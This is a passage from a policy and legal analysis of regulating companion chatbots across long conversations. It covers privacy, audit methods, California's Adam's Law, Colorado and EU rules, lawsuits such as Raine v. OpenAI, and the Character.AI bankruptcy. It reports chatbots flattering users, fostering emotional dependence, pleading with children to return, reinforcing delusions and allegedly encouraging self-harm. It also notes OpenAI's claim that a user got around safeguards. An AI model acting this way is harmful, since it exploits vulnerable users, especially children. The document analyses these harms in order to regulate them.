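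Averages over the whole service can also hide the small group of users who account for much of the emotional use. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, five transcripts contained 60.7% of the messages with signs of overreliance. A regulator should therefore ask for separate rates for the heaviest users and for minors, in addition to the overall rate.

### The privacy cost of linking sessions

Nobody can find a pattern across ninety evenings without knowing that all ninety belong to the same child. Monitoring therefore needs the kind of long, intimate record that privacy law tries to prevent and that the proposed EU KIDS Act would restrict chatbots from using. Nguyen and colleagues warn that safety monitoring could become surveillance, especially if an operator reused the signals to keep people engaged. For example, a list of users who feel they have nobody else to talk to would be valuable to a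 company that sells companionship.

Records can also leak unintentionally. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of chatbot websites, found that some sent conversation titles and users' exact prompts to outside tracking companies. A substantial number also sent users' registered email addresses, which could connect the conversations to names. Many of the leaks were accidental. For example, some trackers routinely collect a web page's title, and the chatbot had put a summary of the conversation there.

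Removing names isn't enough to anonymize a long conversation. For DelusionEval, Moore and colleagues used software to replace identifying details, and eight researchers then checked the text by hand. The team could do this for stretches of up to 20 messages. They didn't release longer histories, which are the ones a conversation-level rule covers, because they judged that anonymizing them reliably was infeasible.

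An operator can reduce the risk by keeping only counts, but then nobody can recheck the counts against the conversations. Akpinar and colleagues also recommend scoring the chatbot's replies rather than the user's messages, encrypting the results, and keeping them no longer than necessary. OpenAI similarly limits how long it keeps its safety summaries.

### Four ways to collect the evidence

A regulator could combine several methods, which differ mainly in who sees the conversations.

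| Method | What the auditor receives | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate reporting | Rates for groups of users | Tracking an operator over time | The operator runs the detector |
| On-device scoring | Counts from users' phones or computers | Counting specific behaviors without a central record | Graders small enough for a phone are less accurate |
| Data donation | Full transcripts from volunteers | Checking graders | Volunteers may be unlike other users |
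| User panel | Usage records linked to repeated questionnaires | Measuring dependence | Random samples contain few rare cases |

Aggregate reporting is the easiest to require of every operator, but summaries aren't automatically anonymous. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) demonstrates attacks that extract private information from the output of systems like Clio. A stronger protection is differential privacy, which adds carefully measured randomness to whatever a system publishes. If D and D′ are two sets of data that differ in one record, a system M satisfies it when, for every set of possible outputs S,

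Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, the published results would be almost the same with or without any one record, so they reveal very little about it. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a system at Google that summarizes chatbot conversations with this guarantee. Google researchers later used it on a real product in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a study of image generation in which they couldn't view individual conversations.

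For a conversation-level rule, the strength of the privacy guarantee depends on what counts as a record. Suppose each conversation is one record, ε is 0.1 and δ is zero. Including a single conversation can then change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1. For a child with ninety conversations, the factor could reach e^9, or about 8,100, which is too large to give useful protection. The operator should therefore treat a user's entire history as one record.

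Differential privacy reduces accuracy only slightly for large groups. If an operator publishes only the number of flagged users, a standard method with ε at 0.1 typically shifts the count by 10 or 15. That shift is negligible for a total of 11,335 but would make a count of 20 unreliable. Differential privacy therefore suits rates across a service but is useless for investigating one family's complaint. It also doesn't prevent an operator from supplying false labels, so an auditor with legal access would have to run the detector on test conversations with known answers.

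With on-device scoring, even the operator's monitoring system couldn't build a central record. The app would count pleas on the child's phone and report only a total, perhaps with noise already added. Existing detectors aren't ready for on-device use. The first step of Akpinar and colleagues' detector relies on numerical summaries of text from an OpenAI model, and when their statistical model worked alone, only about 38% of its flags on Replika excerpts were correct. Nguyen and colleagues ran their graders on their own machines to keep the data private, but the larger models they used wouldn't fit on a phone. An alternative is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a server that even the server's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. *SHIP* (2026), a newer framework for private summaries, describes a Google system that combines such an environment with differential privacy.

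Donated conversations let outsiders read complete histories with the users' permission. For the collection that Nguyen and colleagues used, 167 of the 303 Character.AI and Replika users surveyed agreed to donate, though 37 of those sent only screenshots. People who are ashamed of their conversations may be the least likely to share them, so donations can't establish how common a problem is. Donations are well suited to checking whether a grader agrees with people. The friends and relatives users discuss haven't consented, so researchers should collect no more than they need.

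Of the four methods, only a panel can measure dependence itself. An independent body would recruit users who agree to answer questionnaires for several months and to let researchers link the answers to their usage. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did something similar on a small scale when they combined usage data with surveys. They found that heavy voice users who had many emotional conversations were more likely to agree that they considered ChatGPT a friend. A panel could also establish whether repeated pleas predict later dependence. If they do, a regulator would have a reason to limit them.

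If 0.15% of users are heavily attached, a random panel of 10,000 users would include only about 15 of them. Recruiters would have to oversample heavy users and then give them less weight when estimating overall rates.

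## Who enforces these rules, and what has happened so far?

Reports, audits and user panels are useful to a regulator only if a law lets it demand them. In the United States, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs do most of the enforcing, and California will soon require independent audits. The cases so far have produced many allegations about long conversations but few findings.

### California's Adam's Law

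On September 10, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the law keeps California's broad definition of a companion chatbot, which probably includes some general-purpose assistants. An operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children.

The final text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, lists four "covered harms" from a child's use of a chatbot:

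1. Bodily injury or loss of money that the operator could have foreseen.
2. Foreseeable emotional or psychological harm that would be severe for "a reasonable child".
3. Illegal invasions of privacy that are highly offensive.
4. Unlawful discrimination.

Only the second could cover dependence, and even then the lonely child might not qualify. Losing touch with a few friends may not count as severe, and an operator could argue that a reasonable child wouldn't have become so attached. An objective test means operators aren't liable for every unusual reaction, but the children most at risk may be the ones who react unusually.

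Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess these risks for children and take steps to reduce them. It must cite the public benchmarks it consulted and, if it used nothing else, justify that choice. An operator that ran only public tests of single replies would therefore have to justify doing so in writing, although the law doesn't define an adequate justification.

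From July 1, 2027, operators that admit children must apply default settings that only a parent can change. These limit a child to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day across all of the operator's companion chatbots. They also turn off push notifications and, except for older teenagers, memory of earlier conversations.

The two-hour limit is a daily dose limit. Over ninety evenings it would allow 180 hours of use, four times the lonely child's 45. The other defaults would affect that child more, because the chatbot could no longer send invitations between sessions or bring up the previous day's loneliness.

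Operators must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent certain behaviors, including suggesting that a child needs to return frequently, claiming to be capable of emotion, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, and flattery out of proportion to the context. The lonely child's chatbot does at least the first two. As in Washington, repetition would be the best evidence that the measures were inadequate.

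There may be a gap before these protections begin. The act deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, including the three-hour reminder, apparently as soon as it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the replacements start six months later.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. It is unclear how a court would count violations in a pattern. The maximum for one child would be $450,000 if each of ninety evenings of invitations were a separate negligent violation, but $5,000 if the whole pattern were one.

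Children who suffer actual harm can sue too, though not over a missing risk assessment or audit. If the harm is emotional, it must amount to "serious emotional distress".

### Does an auditor have to test long conversations?

Adam's Law does not require the auditor to test the chatbot in long conversations. The audit covers the operator's "internal controls, processes, and systems", and the auditor has a right to see documents but no express right to test the chatbot. The audit report must describe how the operator's safeguards were tested, but the operator can run those tests itself, on conversations of any length.

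The law mentions "multiturn conversations" only once, in a provision about memory for users aged 16 and 17. An operator can turn on memory by default for these users only if it has effective guardrails against the "degradation" of its safety measures, such as limits on multiturn conversations. An auditor could hardly judge such guardrails without evidence from several sessions. But an operator that leaves memory off avoids this duty, even if its chatbot drifts badly within one long session. A saved chat that a user in this age group chooses to continue also doesn't count as memory if the operator builds no lasting profile from it, so a single chat could run for three months without triggering this duty.

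The audit could also cover long conversations through the risk assessment. If an operator identified dependence or drift as a risk to children, it would have to reduce that risk, and the auditor would have to report on the testing. But the operator writes the assessment, so it largely decides what the auditor examines.

The first audits are due by January 1, 2029, or before release for chatbots that come out later. After that, audits are required every two years and before any substantial modification that increases the risk to children. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. An industry group complained that a companion bill imposed disproportionate costs on startups, according to the California Assembly's *AB 2023*. The exemption addresses that complaint, but it also leaves out many companies that specialize in companions.

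A second law governs the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a state registry that auditors must join starting in 2029. A registered auditor can't seek a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if a financial interest in it would compromise the auditor's independence. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor known for demanding tests with 200-turn conversations might get less work.

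AB 1405 also determines which of two versions of Adam's Law's audit section applies. The version that should now take effect omits four items that the other version would require in the audit report: a list of the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, the methodology, and the lead auditor's certification of the results under penalty of perjury. AB 1405 does require a signed statement that the auditor followed AB 1405's rules. But without the methodology requirement, Adam's Law itself won't require the report to state how long the test conversations were.

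Few people will see the full report. The operator sends the attorney general a summary within 30 business days and posts a "high-level" summary online within 90 days. The attorney general can obtain the full report only "for cause", and the operator can redact trade secrets and private information. Earlier drafts would have sent every report to the attorney general and required an annual public report on the audits. Under the final law, the attorney general may need grounds for suspicion to see a full report, but the operator writes the summary that could provide those grounds. Public complaints, which the attorney general must start collecting by 2028, could also provide grounds.

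### Colorado, Washington and the European Union

Colorado's draft rules deal with time much more directly. The state Attorney General's office filed them on August 11, 2026, to implement a chatbot law passed that year, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The office issued a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the revision kept the January 1, 2027, start date and that final rules would come only shortly before then.

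The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), defines a continuous interaction as one that persists "regardless of temporary pauses" and can run across several chats or characters. A dinner break therefore wouldn't necessarily reset the timer for Colorado's three-hour notice to adults. Washington's bill doesn't specify whether a break would reset its timer. For minors, Colorado's draft requires a disclaimer that stays on the screen.

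The draft also lists factors the department would consider when deciding whether an operator took reasonable measures against simulated emotional dependence in minors. One is whether the operator periodically tests the chatbot with realistic scenarios, including checking whether it uses loneliness or guilt to keep a child talking. Others are whether safeguards still worked after a model update and whether the operator promptly fixed weaknesses. None of these factors sets a minimum conversation length.

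The annual report comes closer to a duty about long conversations, because an operator would have to explain how its protections for minors account for "risks that accumulate over time through continuous interaction". The department could demand records or a demonstration to verify any part of the report, and the operator would have 30 days to comply. An investigator could plausibly ask to see how the chatbot behaves on the ninetieth evening of use. That could be more useful than a California audit summary, but only if the department has the staff and skill to ask for it.

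Business groups and consumer advocates both object to Colorado's approach. Crenshaw objects that the attorney general's promise to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations" isn't binding, and asks for at least a year to comply. Wilson (2026) reports in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* that parents whose children were harmed consider the law's "reasonable measures" wording weak. A clear testing requirement would partly address both complaints, because companies would know what to do and parents would have a standard to hold them to.

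Washington relies more on lawsuits. Violating its chatbot law counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act, so both private individuals and the attorney general can sue. But a private plaintiff must show an injury to "business or property", and Washington's courts have excluded personal injuries and the medical bills that follow from them. A parent who paid for a subscription might qualify, but even a severely dependent child with a free account probably wouldn't. California's law, by contrast, recognizes serious emotional distress.

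The European Union has the strongest powers of inspection, although they don't cover every chatbot. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission can inspect their premises, demand explanations of their algorithms and order access to their data. The AI Act gives the Commission separate powers to evaluate general-purpose models, including through an API or source code, but leaves enforcement of the ban on manipulation mainly to national authorities. A small companion app built on another company's model could escape most of these powers until the KIDS Act or something like it becomes law.

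| Jurisdiction | Who checks the chatbot | What the regulator can obtain | Duty concerning long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The operator, then an independent auditor | A summary, or the full report for cause | None, except guardrails for some teenagers' memory |
| Colorado (August draft) | The operator | An annual report, then records or a demonstration | Explain how protections address risks that accumulate |
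| Washington | The operator | Evidence from investigations and lawsuits | None stated |
| EU (very large platforms) | The operator and an annual auditor | Data, explanations and access to premises | None specific to chatbots |

### Chat logs as evidence

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had used the app for about ten months. The complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* said that he had romantic and sexual exchanges with chatbots, and that he had also withdrawn from others, quit the school basketball team and had trouble at school. Chat logs alone could show his attachment to the chatbots without showing what it displaced in the rest of his life.

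In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She allowed the product-liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction helps a plaintiff who blames an app's memory or notification features, but it is harder to apply to escalating validation, which depends on both the app's design and what the chatbot writes.

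At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they would justify a lawsuit, so her order did not establish that the app was defective or that it caused the death. In January 2026, the company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided either question.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, Adam Raine's parents used the company's own monitoring as evidence. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, and that the rate rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April 2025, the month he died. This trend matters for a conversation-level rule because an increase of at least sixfold over about four months is much harder to dismiss as a false alarm than a single flag.

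The parents claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn users of the danger. OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used the product, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use by getting around safeguards. It also objected that the complaint quoted the conversations selectively.

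These competing counts come from the same logs. A hundred referrals might show that ChatGPT kept trying to help, or that it kept talking after its referrals had plainly failed. A duty like Oregon's, which requires a further response when suicidal statements continue, would make the second interpretation easier to argue, because having recommended a hotline would no longer be enough. A court needs the complete history, including conversations that neither side quotes.

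Future plaintiffs in California may not have the full chat history. Adam's Law requires an operator to keep records for at least three years once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, but this covers only conversations that indicate self-harm or a risk of it. Earlier months of flattery or growing attachment could be missing, and they may be the best evidence of how the harm developed.

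### What governments have done

On October 14, 2026, eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists them as Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also say it can reinforce delusions and encourage self-harm, and that OpenAI misled consumers about its safety. They want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages.

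Florida had sued OpenAI in June and British Columbia in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), which also counts dozens of private suits. OpenAI replied that "no system can be perfect" and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers. No court has yet ruled on whether the eight states' allegations are true.

The states are suing under consumer protection laws, which may suit cases about long conversations better than a wrongful-death claim. To prove deception, a state can compare what a company told the public with what it knew, without reconstructing one person's illness. OpenAI's August 2025 admission that its safeguards can weaken in long interactions may help a state show that earlier assurances of safety left out something the company knew. The admission also helps OpenAI defend its later conduct, because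 the company had by then disclosed the problem.

In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for independent audits and for evaluators to be free to publish their findings without a company's approval, and warned that the companies might be breaking existing state laws. The letter puts the companies on notice, which could help a state prove later that a company ignored a known risk, but it doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. The request for open publication went much further than the confidential reports in Adam's Law.

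In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of its founding act, which lets it study an industry without accusing any company of wrongdoing. The orders are not findings, but they show that an agency can demand internal test results without waiting for a user to sue.

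### Proving what harmed one person

In most civil cases, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. When the main evidence is statistical, courts sometimes compare how often the harm occurs with and without the exposure. If r₁ is the rate among exposed people and r₀ the rate among similar people who weren't exposed, the probability that exposure caused a particular exposed person's harm is roughly

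(r₁ − r₀) / r₁.

This exceeds one half only if exposure more than doubles the risk. Suppose 21% of people who use a cold chatbot show the early sign of dependency that Kirk and colleagues measured. If a relationship-seeking chatbot adds one case for every 23 users, as they estimate, the share would rise to about 25.3%. The formula then gives 4.3 / 25.3, or 17%. A plaintiff with no other evidence would lose, even if the design produced many extra cases across all its users.

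The 21% is only an illustration, and the formula can understate the probability if the chatbot also protected some users. Evidence about one person can also change the estimate. If a chatbot told a child to stop confiding in a parent and the child stopped the next day, the log is more informative about that child's case than the average is. Causation is harder to establish in suicide cases because courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions where the defendant had a special duty or could foresee the suicide.

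A state can enforce duties to test and to respond to warning signs, like those Britain imposes on gambling companies, without proving that a violation harmed a particular person. Families would still have to prove causation to recover damages, which seems fair, since damages are meant to compensate for a particular harm.

### Free speech, federal policy and adults' choices

The First Amendment limits how far American governments can regulate speech. Character Technologies argued that chatbot output is protected speech and that users have a right to receive it. Judge Conway was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that early stage of the case, but she let the company assert its users' First Amendment rights. The settlement left the issue unresolved, and another court could disagree with her.

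If chatbot replies are speech, the strength of the evidence for restricting them matters. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the studies showed correlations and small effects rather than proof of harm. A ban on flattery or expressions of affection could face the same objection, since the trials so far have studied adults and found mostly modest effects. A limit on notifications or session length is easier to defend because it applies whatever the chatbot says. Adam's Law contains both kinds of rule, and under its severability clause the time limits could survive if a court struck down the restrictions on praise.

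Federal policy also threatens state rules. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's preference for light regulation. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. Trump also told officials in the order to leave state child-safety protections in place when drafting a proposed federal law, so rules for minors are safer than rules for adults, at least under that order.

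There is also a good argument that adults should be free to choose an affectionate chatbot companion. Some people find comfort in one, and a state doesn't normally stop an adult from spending every evening with a possessive friend. Adam's Law applies only to children in principle, but an operator that doesn't determine its users' ages must give everyone the same defaults. An adult on such a service could face a two-hour daily limit that the operator can't lift without an age check, which would reduce the adult's privacy.

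For adults, a regulator could restrict chatbot conduct that interferes with choice, rather than restrict relationships with chatbots. An adult could ask for warmth and still have the right to leave without the chatbot pleading with them to stay, to turn off memory, and to see a summary of their use. This wouldn't protect everyone, since someone can freely choose a companion and later be unable to stop. It is still a better starting point than a general ban, because there is little evidence that warmth damages the average adult's health.

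### When the operator goes bankrupt

An operator can also go bankrupt before a regulator finishes its work. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, and sought to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Two days later, a group of attorneys general told the court that the company had "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues" that any sale must address, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

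An operator that keeps running during bankruptcy must still obey state law, and governments can generally continue cases that enforce safety rules. But private lawsuits usually stop while the court decides who gets paid. Unpaid fines and damages are added to the company's other debts, so a penalty of $15,000 per child may bring in very little. A buyer can often acquire the company's assets without its liabilities.

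According to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, the Character.AI assets scheduled for auction on December 1 included chats from 2.1 million minors, even though the attorneys general said the company had promised users that it would never sell their data. Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, counted 41 states and the District of Columbia among the sale's opponents. The company had stopped letting minors hold open-ended chats in 2025, but their old conversations remained. Adam's Law will forbid operators to sell children's personal information gathered through a companion chatbot, but only from July 2027.

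Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argued that the models raised a similar problem, because the company might have built them from data it had no right to use. He wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew how the company had built the models. But during a delay the assets lose value, and creditors, who may include injured families, wait longer to be paid.

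Excluding children's conversations from a sale would protect the children's privacy but leave open what happens to the records. Deleting them could destroy evidence that a family or a state needs to prove a pattern, while keeping them would leave millions of intimate records with a company that may soon have no staff to guard them. A court could instead give the relevant records to an independent custodian, who would release them only for a lawsuit or investigation and delete them by a fixed date.

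Future laws could prepare for this by requiring larger operators to set aside money for safekeeping, and by making a buyer continue any counts that a conversation-level rule requires. Otherwise, a sale would reset those counts. A child who had received invitations on 29 of the past 30 evenings would start at zero under the new owner, even though the character was the same.
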